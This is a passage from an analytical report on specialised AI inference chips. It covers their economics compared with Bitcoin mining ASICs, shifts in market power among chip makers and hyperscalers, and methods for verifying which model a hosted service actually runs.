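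A mining ASIC is also tied to a hash function rather than to a single currency. Bitmain's *Antminer S23 Hyd. Product Manual* (2025) lists Bitcoin and two smaller currencies that split from it, Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin SV, because all three use SHA-256. A miner could attack one of the smaller currencies and then return to Bitcoin with its machines worth as much as before. Bitcoin SV suffered attacks of this kind in 2021. The argument for ASICs is therefore strongest for the currency that has most of the hardware for its hash function, and it doesn't address the concern about one company supplying that hardware.

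### Mining compared with inference

| Feature | Bitcoin mining | Language-model inference |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The same function since 2009 | Matrix multiplication is stable, but developers replace weights within months |
| Memory | 96 bytes for each round | Gigabytes of weights, plus a KV cache for each user |
| Reward | A fixed number of coins, shared by hash rate | Payment for useful tokens, with no fixed total |
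| Checking an output | One double hash | Usually means running the model again |

Mining's large efficiency gains don't carry over to inference. The first step beyond GPUs made mining 40 times as efficient because GPUs had no efficient instructions for hashing. GPUs do have them for matrix multiplication, so a narrower chip has little overhead left to remove. Inference chips can still gain a lot by reducing memory traffic, which Bitcoin mining never had. Ethash mining did depend on memory traffic, so it resembles decode more closely than SHA-256 mining does, and seven years after Ethash's launch, specialised machines were only about three times as efficient as GPUs. But Ethash's table changed every few days, so nobody could build it into a circuit. A chip with a model's weights wired into it doesn't have to read them from memory, and mining has no precedent for that.

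Monero's experience carries over to chips hard-wired for one model. A single software update made Monero's ASICs useless for mining it, and a new model can similarly draw customers away from a hard-wired chip. The chip's loss is less complete, because it can still run the old model, which some customers may prefer. Programmable inference chips can load the new model, so their position is closer to that of Bitcoin's ASICs.

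Late delivery is costly in both fields. Designers of Bitcoin mining chips could start work years ahead because they knew the hash function would stay the same, but designers of a hard-wired model chip have to wait for the model's weights.

If several companies ever sell hard-wired chips for the same model, they may find, as miners did, that using the newest manufacturing process matters more than improving the design further. That is less likely while designers still disagree about how to store the weights and where to put the KV cache.

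New inference chips probably won't force GPUs out of use as ASICs did in mining. If better hardware doubles the world's mining capacity, every old machine's revenue halves, because the number of coins stays the same. Doubling inference capacity might also halve the price of a token, but if customers then bought three times as many tokens, total revenue would rise by half. Owners of old GPUs would earn less per token but still have plenty of customers.

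Electricity is also a smaller part of the cost of inference than of mining, where it makes up most of a firm's operating expenses. For a fully batched H200 running Llama 3.1 8B, electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would make up only about $0.003 of the $0.04 that a million tokens cost in theory. The price of those tokens could fall by more than 90% before the owner saved money by switching the GPU off. Where electricity is scarce, as OpenAI says it is at its sites, an operator may still remove a working GPU to free its power for a more efficient chip, as a miner would.

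*Bitcoin mining capitulation* reports that mining firms such as Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf have recently signed multibillion-dollar agreements to supply AI datacentres. They can reuse their sites and power connections, but not their ASICs. The Cambridge survey found that most firms sell or repurpose retired machines, but a SHA-256 chip can only go to another miner, usually one with cheaper electricity.

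Mining and inference differ most in how easily their results can be checked. In late July 2026 miners needed 5.4 × 10²³ tries on average to find a block, and anyone could verify the result with one. A buyer of mining chips doesn't have to trust the maker's claims about accuracy, because a wrong hash earns nothing. Miners can even accept occasional errors in exchange for running a chip at a lower voltage. An error in a language model's output may go unnoticed, and so may the effects of coarser weights. A maker of inference chips therefore has to convince customers that the chips' answers are as good as a GPU's, as well as cheaper.

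## Who gains market power when inference hardware specialises

Specialisation left Bitcoin mining with one dominant hardware maker, Bitmain. In AI, the dominant company, NVIDIA, sells general-purpose chips, and observers disagree about whether more specialised chips will weaken it or mainly help a few other large companies.

On one view, every specialised chip gives buyers an alternative, so NVIDIA will lose customers and have to cut prices. *Nvidia faces smaller AI chip share as alternatives grow, Akarca says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a similar prediction from the founder of the startup Callosum, who expects businesses to match different tasks to different chips.

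The opposing view is that alternatives to third-party GPUs mostly help companies that can pay the non-recurring engineering (NRE) costs and keep the chips busy with their own traffic. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says that companies hoping to lead in AI "cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU", according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*. Tan has an interest in saying this because Broadcom sells chip design services, but if he is right, companies too small to develop their own chips can't lead in AI.

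### NVIDIA's share of AI computing

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that NVIDIA's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. The estimates date from January 2026 and cover chips sold since 2022. In November, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) still put NVIDIA's share at about three fifths.

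In January, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) forecast that GPUs from all makers would account for 69.7% of AI servers shipped in 2026, and ASICs for 27.8%. *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (TrendForce, 2026) expects the ASIC share to reach nearly 40% by 2030. In April, *Server Market Bulletin* (TrendForce, 2026) lowered the 2026 ASIC figure slightly because delays to Meta's own chip had increased demand for GPUs.

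All of these figures include chips used for training, and many chips do both training and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also measures computing power by peak 8-bit arithmetic, which is a poor guide to decode speed. By that measure, one of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips would count as about 1.7 H100s, although it has 4.6 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Epoch AI leaves out Jalapeño and the chips designed by Groq, Cerebras, Meta and Microsoft, though it says Meta's and Microsoft's are far less numerous than Google's and Amazon's.

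Claims about inference alone conflict. Introl's *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point*, from a company that sells datacentre services, cites analysts who expect NVIDIA's share of inference to fall from over 90% to between 20% and 30% by 2028. In June 2026, however, DIGITIMES's *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* described NVIDIA's dominance as spreading further into inference. The broader counts are more reliable and show NVIDIA well ahead, though a large minority of the market uses something else.

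### Customers that build rival chips

Most of that minority belongs to very large companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Google alone has about 25% of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Its TPUs provide almost 4 million of those, or nearly a fifth of the world total. The other four hyperscalers got most of their computing power from NVIDIA. Custom chips have taken a significant share from NVIDIA, but ownership of computing power has become more concentrated, partly because the hyperscalers also spent heavily on GPUs.

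NVIDIA's sales show little damage so far. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, puts the company's datacentre revenue for the quarter reported in November at $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion of that, up 71%, and everyone else spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. These growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of the revenue fell from about 69% to 56% over the year.

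Many of the other buyers are neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI hardware. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, argues that NVIDIA needs them as a defence against the hyperscalers' chips. NVIDIA has supported them financially, including through $32 billion in lease agreements, but is becoming more selective about which ones it supports. Tunguz thinks this will return bargaining power to the hyperscalers. He also counts the leading AI developers among the customers that don't build competing chips, although OpenAI now does.

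### The savings from an in-house chip

A company that designs its own chip avoids paying most of NVIDIA's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

Suppose a company could design a chip as good as a $35,000 GPU and buy it from a manufacturing partner for $12,800, twice the production cost. The company would save about $22,000 per chip, so a $500 million design programme would break even after about 22,500 chips.

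| Chips needed | Development cost per chip | Total cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $250,000 | $262,800 |
| 22,500 | $22,200 | $35,000 |
| 8 million | $63 | $12,863 |

OpenAI aims to have its own chips powering 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029. At 1,250 W per Jalapeño chip, including each chip's share of the surrounding system, that would take about 8 million chips. A hospital group or university that needs 2,000 would be far better off buying GPUs.

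Google's costs suggest that designing its own chips saves money. In Epoch AI's data for late 2024, Google paid about $4,100 for a TPU v6e with 93% of the H100's peak 8-bit arithmetic, while an H100 cost $25,000. The v6e has about half the H100's memory bandwidth, so its price was about a sixth of the H100's per unit of peak arithmetic and a third per unit of bandwidth. These comparisons exclude what Google spends on its own chip designers.

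Other companies benefit from such savings only if the owner sells the chips or rents them out cheaply. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño because it needs every chip it can get. Customers could still gain through lower prices for OpenAI's models, but a rival developer can't use the chip to compete with OpenAI. Google does let outsiders use its TPUs, and TrendForce says Google increasingly sells them to clients such as Anthropic.

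Anthropic's position shows why a model developer might want its own chip anyway. It gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, and Google also competes with it in language models. In August 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was looking to start designing its own chips. Even if a chip never reached large-scale production, it could help Anthropic negotiate with suppliers, as long as they believed the chip might get there.

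An in-house inference chip doesn't end its owner's dependence on NVIDIA. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip isn't designed for training, so the company still relies heavily on NVIDIA and others for that work.

Chinese companies have a further reason to design their own chips, since US export controls can cut off their supply. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook NVIDIA as the leading source of AI computing power in China after NVIDIA's official exports paused. DeepSeek is also moving towards its own inference chip, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026).

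### What happened to the startups

Smaller buyers have to rely on companies that sell specialised chips to anyone. Jon Peddie Research counts 154 suppliers of AI processors and 295 products, though many of these are for phones, cars or robots. It also finds that consolidation has begun and expects some suppliers to disappear.

In December 2025 NVIDIA agreed to license inference technology from Groq, one of the best-known independent chip designers, for a reported $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff moved to NVIDIA, while Groq continued as a separate company. NVIDIA used the technology rather than shelving it, and had a Groq-based rack in full production eight months later. But customers now had to buy Groq's newest chip from NVIDIA, so it no longer gave them an alternative supplier.

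AMD then bought Taalas, completing the purchase on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, up to $1.4 billion of which is conditional (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). The full price is almost 100 times the $30 million Taalas had spent on its first product. Futurum thinks AMD was paying partly for Taalas's ability to turn a finished model into a chip in two months, at a time when AI tools are making new designs cheaper to start.

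The Taalas deal could increase competition between AMD and NVIDIA, since it gives AMD a technology that NVIDIA lacks. It also gives Taalas's hard-wired chip access to AMD's server racks, software and customers. But AMD plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs, so buyers may get another AMD product instead of a separate supplier.

Etched has stayed independent. Udinmwen (2026), in *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*, put its value at $10.3 billion at the start of August 2026, and SiliconANGLE gives $21 billion for a round that raised another $700 million. Investors evidently think a new company can still challenge NVIDIA in inference, but these valuations are based mostly on expected sales, since Etched delivered its first rack only in August.

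Competition authorities have not stopped either deal. AMD's agreement required regulatory approvals, and the purchase closed about three months after AMD announced it. NVIDIA's deal with Groq was a non-exclusive licence, which companies generally don't have to report to US regulators in advance, whereas they must report large mergers. An outright purchase would have been riskier. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block NVIDIA's purchase of the chip designer Arm, and NVIDIA abandoned the deal two months later.

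Regulators can treat a licensing deal as a merger even if it isn't structured as one. In 2024 Britain's competition regulator decided that a merger had taken place when Microsoft hired most of the AI company Inflection's staff and licensed its models. It cleared the deal because it saw no serious harm to competition. By the same reasoning, a regulator could treat a licence like Groq's as a merger, but it would still have to show that losing one small, fast-growing rival harmed customers.

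### Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers

A company that replaces NVIDIA's chips with its own becomes dependent on other companies. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, and Broadcom turns the design into a physical layout and places the orders with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom.

| Chip | Outside design partner | Factory | Where the weights sit |
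|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | None | TSMC | HBM |
| Google TPU v7 | Broadcom | TSMC | HBM |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Broadcom | TSMC | HBM |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | None | TSMC | SRAM |
| Groq LP30 | None | Samsung | SRAM |
| Taalas HC1 | None | TSMC, older process | Read-only memory |

Design partners are the easiest of these to replace. A company can hire more engineers and do the physical design itself, or move to one of Broadcom's competitors, though a change delays the next chip. Switching factories is harder because engineers have to redo much of the layout for each manufacturer's process. Introl, a vendor, says on its blog that all the major custom chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process and demand is about three times what the factories can supply. The blog is weak evidence for the exact ratio, but NVIDIA's Rubin uses the same family of processes, so NVIDIA and its challengers compete for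 some of the same production lines.

Large orders help in that competition. Tunguz reports that NVIDIA has $390 billion in purchase commitments. Suppliers can build new capacity based on such commitments, which a startup can't match. Amazon uses its size differently. Jon Peddie Research describes an agreement under which Amazon receives warrants (rights to buy shares) in Qualcomm, linked to purchases of up to $60 billion. Amazon therefore profits as both a shareholder and a customer if the chips succeed.

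Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI puts its usual price at $10 to $20 per GB, so the 192 GB in a B200 would cost $1,900 to $3,800, or about 30% to 60% of the cost of producing the chip. Custom chips use just as much. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) says Broadcom's newest packaging can hold up to 12 HBM stacks. When AMD (2026) bought the memory software company MEXT in June, it called memory "a critical constraint". If chip designers together need more HBM than the three companies can make, much of the profit that NVIDIA loses could go to the memory makers.

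Etched's chips now need HBM, and SK Hynix, which makes HBM, has invested in Etched. Owning part of the company gives SK Hynix a reason to keep it supplied, and SK Hynix gains another large customer besides NVIDIA.

Custom chips that use HBM and TSMC's newest processes give their owners bargaining power over NVIDIA but not over TSMC or the memory makers, so they mostly move the bottleneck up the supply chain. Chips that keep the weights in SRAM or in their wiring can relieve the memory shortage, and Groq's LP30 also avoids TSMC. But the LP30 and Taalas's technology are now part of the product plans of NVIDIA and AMD, which want to run them alongside GPUs that use large amounts of HBM.

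### Whether general-purpose chips lose their funding

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue more broadly in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that specialisation leaves some users behind. For decades, they say, better CPUs attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements. When big users switch to specialised chips, fewer buyers share the cost of improving CPUs, so CPUs improve more slowly and more users leave.

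The pace of improvement matters because it decides how long a specialised chip keeps its lead. If a chip starts out *k* times as good as a general-purpose one that improves by a share *g* each year, its lead lasts

**years = log *k* ÷ log(1 + *g*)**

Thompson and Spanuth report that CPU performance per dollar rose by 48% a year in the early 2000s but by only 8% a year about a decade later. At the faster rate, CPUs erase a specialised chip's twofold lead in 1.8 years, which is barely enough time to design and sell the chip. At the slower rate they take 9 years, so many more specialised chips are worth designing.

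In "The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology", Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth expect computing to split into a fast lane, which uses specialised chips, and a slow lane, which uses general-purpose ones. Users stay in the slow lane if their work gains little from specialised hardware, if their market is too small to repay the development cost, or if they can't coordinate with others who need the same chip. Someone who runs an unusual model for a few hundred scientists could be left with general-purpose chips even if a specialised chip would run the model 100 times as fast.

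In their account, GPUs are specialised chips that drew users away from CPUs. By the same argument, GPUs could lose inference users to more specialised chips. Hyperscalers run the largest and most regular workloads, and if they moved them to their own chips, universities and small companies would have to pay a larger share of NVIDIA's development costs.

Even if every hyperscaler stopped buying from NVIDIA, the company would have far more money for engineering than it had when it developed Blackwell. In the quarter it reported in November, customers other than hyperscalers spent $47.5 billion on its datacentre products, as much as all its datacentre customers spent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024. Some of that revenue is less secure than it looks, though, because it comes from neoclouds, which rent many of their GPUs to hyperscalers.

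Market growth also offsets a falling share. If NVIDIA's share dropped from 60% to 40% while the market tripled, its sales would still double. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the backward cycle probably won't start while that continues. GPUs are also improving much faster than CPUs did in the period that worried Thompson and Spanuth. Their argument would apply more to GPUs if AI spending levelled off after the hyperscalers had built their own mature chips.

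### The hardware lottery

Market power over chips can also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" to describe when an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out the key methods by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were too slow at the parallel arithmetic they needed. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, she notes, other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Video games had paid for GPU development, so neural networks owed part of their success to luck.

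Hooker worries that hardware built for today's neural networks will make it more expensive to try anything different. She points to capsule networks, a proposed alternative for recognising images. Their unusual operations ran slowly on GPUs and TPUs because engineers had written fast code only for common operations.

Specialised inference chips could make it harder for new model architectures to compete. Suppose a new architecture needs 20% less arithmetic than a transformer but runs only on GPUs, while transformers can run on chips that cost half as much per operation. The new architecture would cost 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times as much to run as the transformer. Its developers would probably give up on it, and chip makers would see no demand for hardware suited to it. Etched's original transformer-only chip would have had this effect if it had become the standard.

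Most inference chips have stayed programmable, and Etched dropped its narrow design. The dominance of transformers hasn't stopped large developers from changing important parts of them. Alibaba, for example, replaced much of the ordinary attention in Qwen3.5 with a different mechanism. AI systems that write fast code for new chips, as Codex did for Jalapeño, should also help unusual model designs, since missing software was a large part of what held back capsule networks.

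Researchers have little variety in hardware to lose. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks which AI chips are mentioned in published research and projects that NVIDIA's will account for about 91% of the 2026 total. Ideas that run badly on NVIDIA's GPUs are therefore already at a disadvantage. More kinds of chips could help some of these ideas, but only if researchers can get access to the chips, and outsiders can't use one that OpenAI keeps for itself.

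### Open weights and buyer lock-in

Hard-wired chips give open-weight models an advantage over closed ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights and start designing a chip around them, as Taalas did with Meta's Llama for its first chip. The owner of a closed model would have to share its weights, its most valuable secret, with the chip designer, and the masks sent to the factory would contain them too. The owner could design the chip itself, but only the largest developers can afford that.

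Open weights also help makers of programmable inference chips, who need well-known models to run on their chips and to use in comparisons with GPUs. Several companies can then sell access to the same model and compete on speed and price. Licences can limit this competition. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for permission to use it.

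The buyer of a hard-wired chip risks being stuck with an ageing model, and low running costs make it tempting to keep selling that model's answers instead of buying new chips. A server with ten HC1 cards draws 2,500 W, so at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about $0.0008 per million tokens. Running a newer model of the same size on a fully batched H200 would cost about $0.04 per million tokens in total, 50 times as much. Since the owner has already paid for the HC1s, switching makes sense only if customers will pay noticeably more for the newer model's answers.

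The buyer may also be tied to the manufacturer. A GPU user can get new weights from any developer, but only AMD can make the next chip on Taalas's shared layers. The buyer could protect itself by agreeing on a price for future updates before its first order, or by using hard-wired chips for a small part of its traffic and GPUs for the rest.

Customers who pay by the token face much less risk when a model ages, because they can switch providers with modest changes to their software. The company that owns the chips bears most of the loss. Customers face more risk when the chip is built into a product, such as a car or a household robot, because they can't easily replace the model and the manufacturer may have little reason to offer a new one.

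## Whether specialised chips make it easier to check which model is running

The text and bill a user gets from a hosted language model don't show which model wrote the text. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model than it advertised, or by storing the weights in fewer bits. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, in which the outputs of 11 didn't match Meta's published weights. A chip that can run only one model would solve only part of this problem.

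### Identity, execution and coverage

Anyone checking a deployed model has to confirm three things. Model identity means the weights in use are the ones the provider promised or an evaluator tested. Correct execution means the provider ran those weights properly, with the agreed prompt, number format and sampling settings. Coverage means both hold for all traffic, including requests the checker never saw.

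Errors in execution can be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The bug was in the serving software, so checking only the weights would have missed it.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, combine identity and execution in one condition, which must hold for every input in the customer's workload:

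**distance(outputs of the service, outputs of the promised model) ≤ ε**

The distance compares the probabilities of complete answers, and ε is a small tolerance. The definition also requires the charge to match the published price for the tokens used. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that misreported token counts leave no trace in the output, which makes this requirement even harder to check from outside.

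A customer mainly cares about identity and execution for its own requests. A regulator that has evaluated a model also wants to know that all other users are getting the same one. A country checking whether a treaty partner is keeping to an AI agreement cares most about coverage, because the partner could break the agreement in one hidden datacentre while every inspected one complies.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

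Checking would be easy if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, but chatbots normally choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Answers vary even when an operator turns this randomness off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

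The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each number and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Floating-point arithmetic keeps more digits but still rounds, so the order of the additions affects the result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and every later token is then predicted from different text.

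A GPU normally produces the same results each time it runs the same batch of requests. But the software splits long sums among the GPU's cores differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how many other customers are using the service. The same request can therefore produce different results at different times. Thinking Machines Lab notes that CPUs and TPUs have this problem too.

The researchers then rewrote the software so that it added numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the running time by 62%, from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34% slowdown for a later version. GPUs can therefore give repeatable answers, but few operators will accept such a slowdown just to make checking easier.

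### Testing outputs from outside

An outsider can still look for statistical differences. Bruckner's test relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, each model gives some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. One version of Qwen3 answered 42 every time. The test asks ten such questions in four languages and compares the frequencies of the answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. The distance between the two sets of frequencies ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if the answers don't overlap.

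Across 165 models, the typical distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.14, compared with 0.46 for different models. With the cut-off set so that both errors were equally common, the test rejected the right model 7.3% of the time and accepted a wrong one 7.3% of the time. A shorter version with 240 questions had an error rate of 9.5% and cost at most a few cents.

An error rate of 7.3% is good enough for screening but not for an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 services ran the wrong model, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 that ran the right one, so only 40% of the flagged services would be running the wrong model. Bruckner also compared pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In 10 of 34 pairs, the distance between the providers was greater than the distance between the most similar 5% of different models. These differences could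 have innocent explanations, such as an updated version or a number format that the developer approves.

Bruckner's substitutes were entirely different models, and a lower-precision copy of the right model is harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how well a simple text classifier could tell Llama 3 at 16 bits from copies at 8 and 4 bits, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The classifier scored 0.99 and 1.00 respectively for the model with 70 billion weights, but only 0.45 and 0.53 for the one with 8 billion. Zhou and colleagues report a median detection rate of 77.4% for the test that Gao and colleagues used.

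One big advantage of output tests is that they need no help from the provider. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies and found no cryptographic or hardware protection that a customer could adopt alone against a dishonest provider.

### Re-running a sample

A checker can look inside the calculation if the provider helps. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's last layer every 32 tokens. The fingerprint contains the 128 largest values, because rounding errors mostly affect small ones. A compact encoding reduces it to 258 bytes, whereas the layer's full output for those tokens would take 262 KB.

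The checker runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model. Because the answer already exists, the checker can process all the tokens together, as in prefill, which is much faster than generating them. It then compares the values. Each is a floating-point number with an exponent, which gives its rough size, and further digits. The checker rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree or if the other digits differ too much.

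Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software had at most 28 disagreements. Using another model caused at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to the prompt, even one to praise tacos, caused at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues warn that it may miss slight fine-tuning, and that it separates 8-bit from 16-bit calculations by only a small margin.

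A provider can also cheat by writing the answer with a small, cheap model and then running it once through the promised model to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. The provider and checker share a random seed, the number from which software generates all its random choices. A common way to pick a token is to add a random number to each candidate's score and take the highest total. With the same seed, the checker can repeat this and calculate

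**gap = highest total − total for the provider's token**

If the checker's totals are 9.31 for "Paris" and 9.30 for "Lyon", and the provider chose "Lyon", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. Choosing a token with a total of 6.2 would give a gap of 3.1, which is much more suspicious. In honest runs more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

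This method separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Storing the KV cache in 8 bits, a smaller change, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The checker's hardware also mattered. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest examples came from a mixture of A100 and H200 GPUs. A few thousand tokens were enough when the checker and provider used the same hardware and software.

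A checker doesn't have to re-run everything. If a provider cheats on a share *f* of requests and the checker examines *n* at random, each conclusively, the chance of missing all the cheating is

**(1 − *f*)ⁿ**

If a provider cheats on 5% of requests, a checker who examines 100 at random has a 0.6% chance of missing all the cheating. *IMMACULATE* argues that such audits work because cheating is profitable only if the provider does it often. That holds for a company trying to cut costs, but someone who wants to misuse a model may need only a few requests. If one request in 10,000 is improper, the checker has to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

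The sample must also come from real traffic. A customer can test an open-weight model today by requesting answers at temperature zero, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could serve the proper model only for those requests. Both methods require the checker to have the weights. The owner of a closed model can therefore check its own servers, but an outside auditor needs the owner to give it access to them.

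### Attestation

Attestation provides evidence of what the hardware is running. The processor measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that the checker can trace to the manufacturer. It also encrypts the memory so the operator can't read or alter the program while it runs. Identifying the model also requires the measured software to check the weight file against a known hash before loading it.

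Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this protection slows inference on a server with eight B200s. With well-chosen settings, it reduced throughput by about 1 to 3%, mostly because of encrypted traffic between chips. With unmodified serving software, the loss could reach 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and their study assumes the protection is secure and measures only speed.

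Physical attacks have weakened that security. SecurityWeek reports that researchers extracted attestation keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, and that the keys could let an attacker run AI workloads without the protection that NVIDIA's GPUs are supposed to certify. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a datacentre's operator has. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says a proper fix requires changes to the processor's memory encryption and that waiting for one isn't realistic. Attestation is therefore useful against a remote hacker or a dishonest employee without access to the hardware, but weak against a company or government that controls the datacentre.

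### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can prove mathematically that a particular set of weights produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment, a short number that ties the provider to those weights, and then supplies a proof with each answer. The checker needs neither the weights nor trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights, so it would allow outsiders to check closed models.

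The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a new system and compares it with zkLLM, from 2024, and FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures zkLLM on a smaller model and proposes a much faster protocol.

| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Size of proof |
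|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 s | 0.2 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401B | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB |
| Lightweight protocol | Llama 2 7B | 6 ms to commit, then less than 1 ms per opened value | 3.4 MB |

The lightweight protocol is fast because it reveals only the values along one path through the network, so a single check may miss cheating elsewhere. The other three cover the whole calculation. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, but its proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million tokens. An auditor could afford to check a sample of requests at that price, but a provider couldn't afford proofs for every customer.

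These systems also require exact arithmetic. Sable replaces the model's floating-point calculations with integer ones, and the provider has to serve that integer version. On one standard text, its most likely next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. Solberg also warns that Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each of its proofs covers only one token, and it doesn't check random sampling.

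### What repeatable hardware would add

Specialised chips could make it simpler to check a model by re-running it. Groq's compiler schedules every operation in advance, so the same compiled program always adds numbers in the same order. This removes the variation in outputs only if the compiler also keeps that order for every batch size. Otherwise, as on a GPU, two customers could get different answers to the same prompt because their requests ran in batches of different sizes.

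A hard-wired model chip can make outputs easier to reproduce, and so to check, because its wiring can fix the order in which it adds up each output, however many users it serves. Integer arithmetic also makes these sums reproducible, since whole numbers give the same total in any order. The first TPU used 8-bit integers, so reproducible sums don't require a new chip or a built-in model.

Exact repeatability would make small changes to a model much easier to detect. If a modified model chooses the same token as the original 97% of the time, there is a 95% chance of at least one difference in 100 tokens. On repeatable hardware, a single difference shows that something has changed, provided it persists when the checker repeats the test. On ordinary GPUs, runs of the original model can also differ in 1 or 2 tokens out of 100, so the checker needs far more text to be sure.

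But the checker needs access to the same kind of chip. Anyone can rent an H200 to check another H200, but OpenAI doesn't sell Jalapeño, so an outsider would have to compare its answers with those of a different processor. Small differences even between two generations of NVIDIA GPU caused trouble for Karvonen and colleagues, and a chip with different arithmetic could produce larger differences even when it is running the right model. OpenAI could help by publishing exact rules for Jalapeño's arithmetic, so software on other machines could reproduce it, though slowly.

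### Fixed weights, changeable behaviour

An operator can't save money by replacing the main weights on a hard-wired chip with a smaller or lower-precision set. This makes it easier to verify which model is running, without relying on a secret key.

The model's behaviour can still change. The HC1 accepts LoRA adapters, and Bajic says its context window is configurable. The operator also chooses the system prompt, the temperature and any output filters. A checker therefore has to verify the adapter and these settings separately, using the methods already needed for GPUs.

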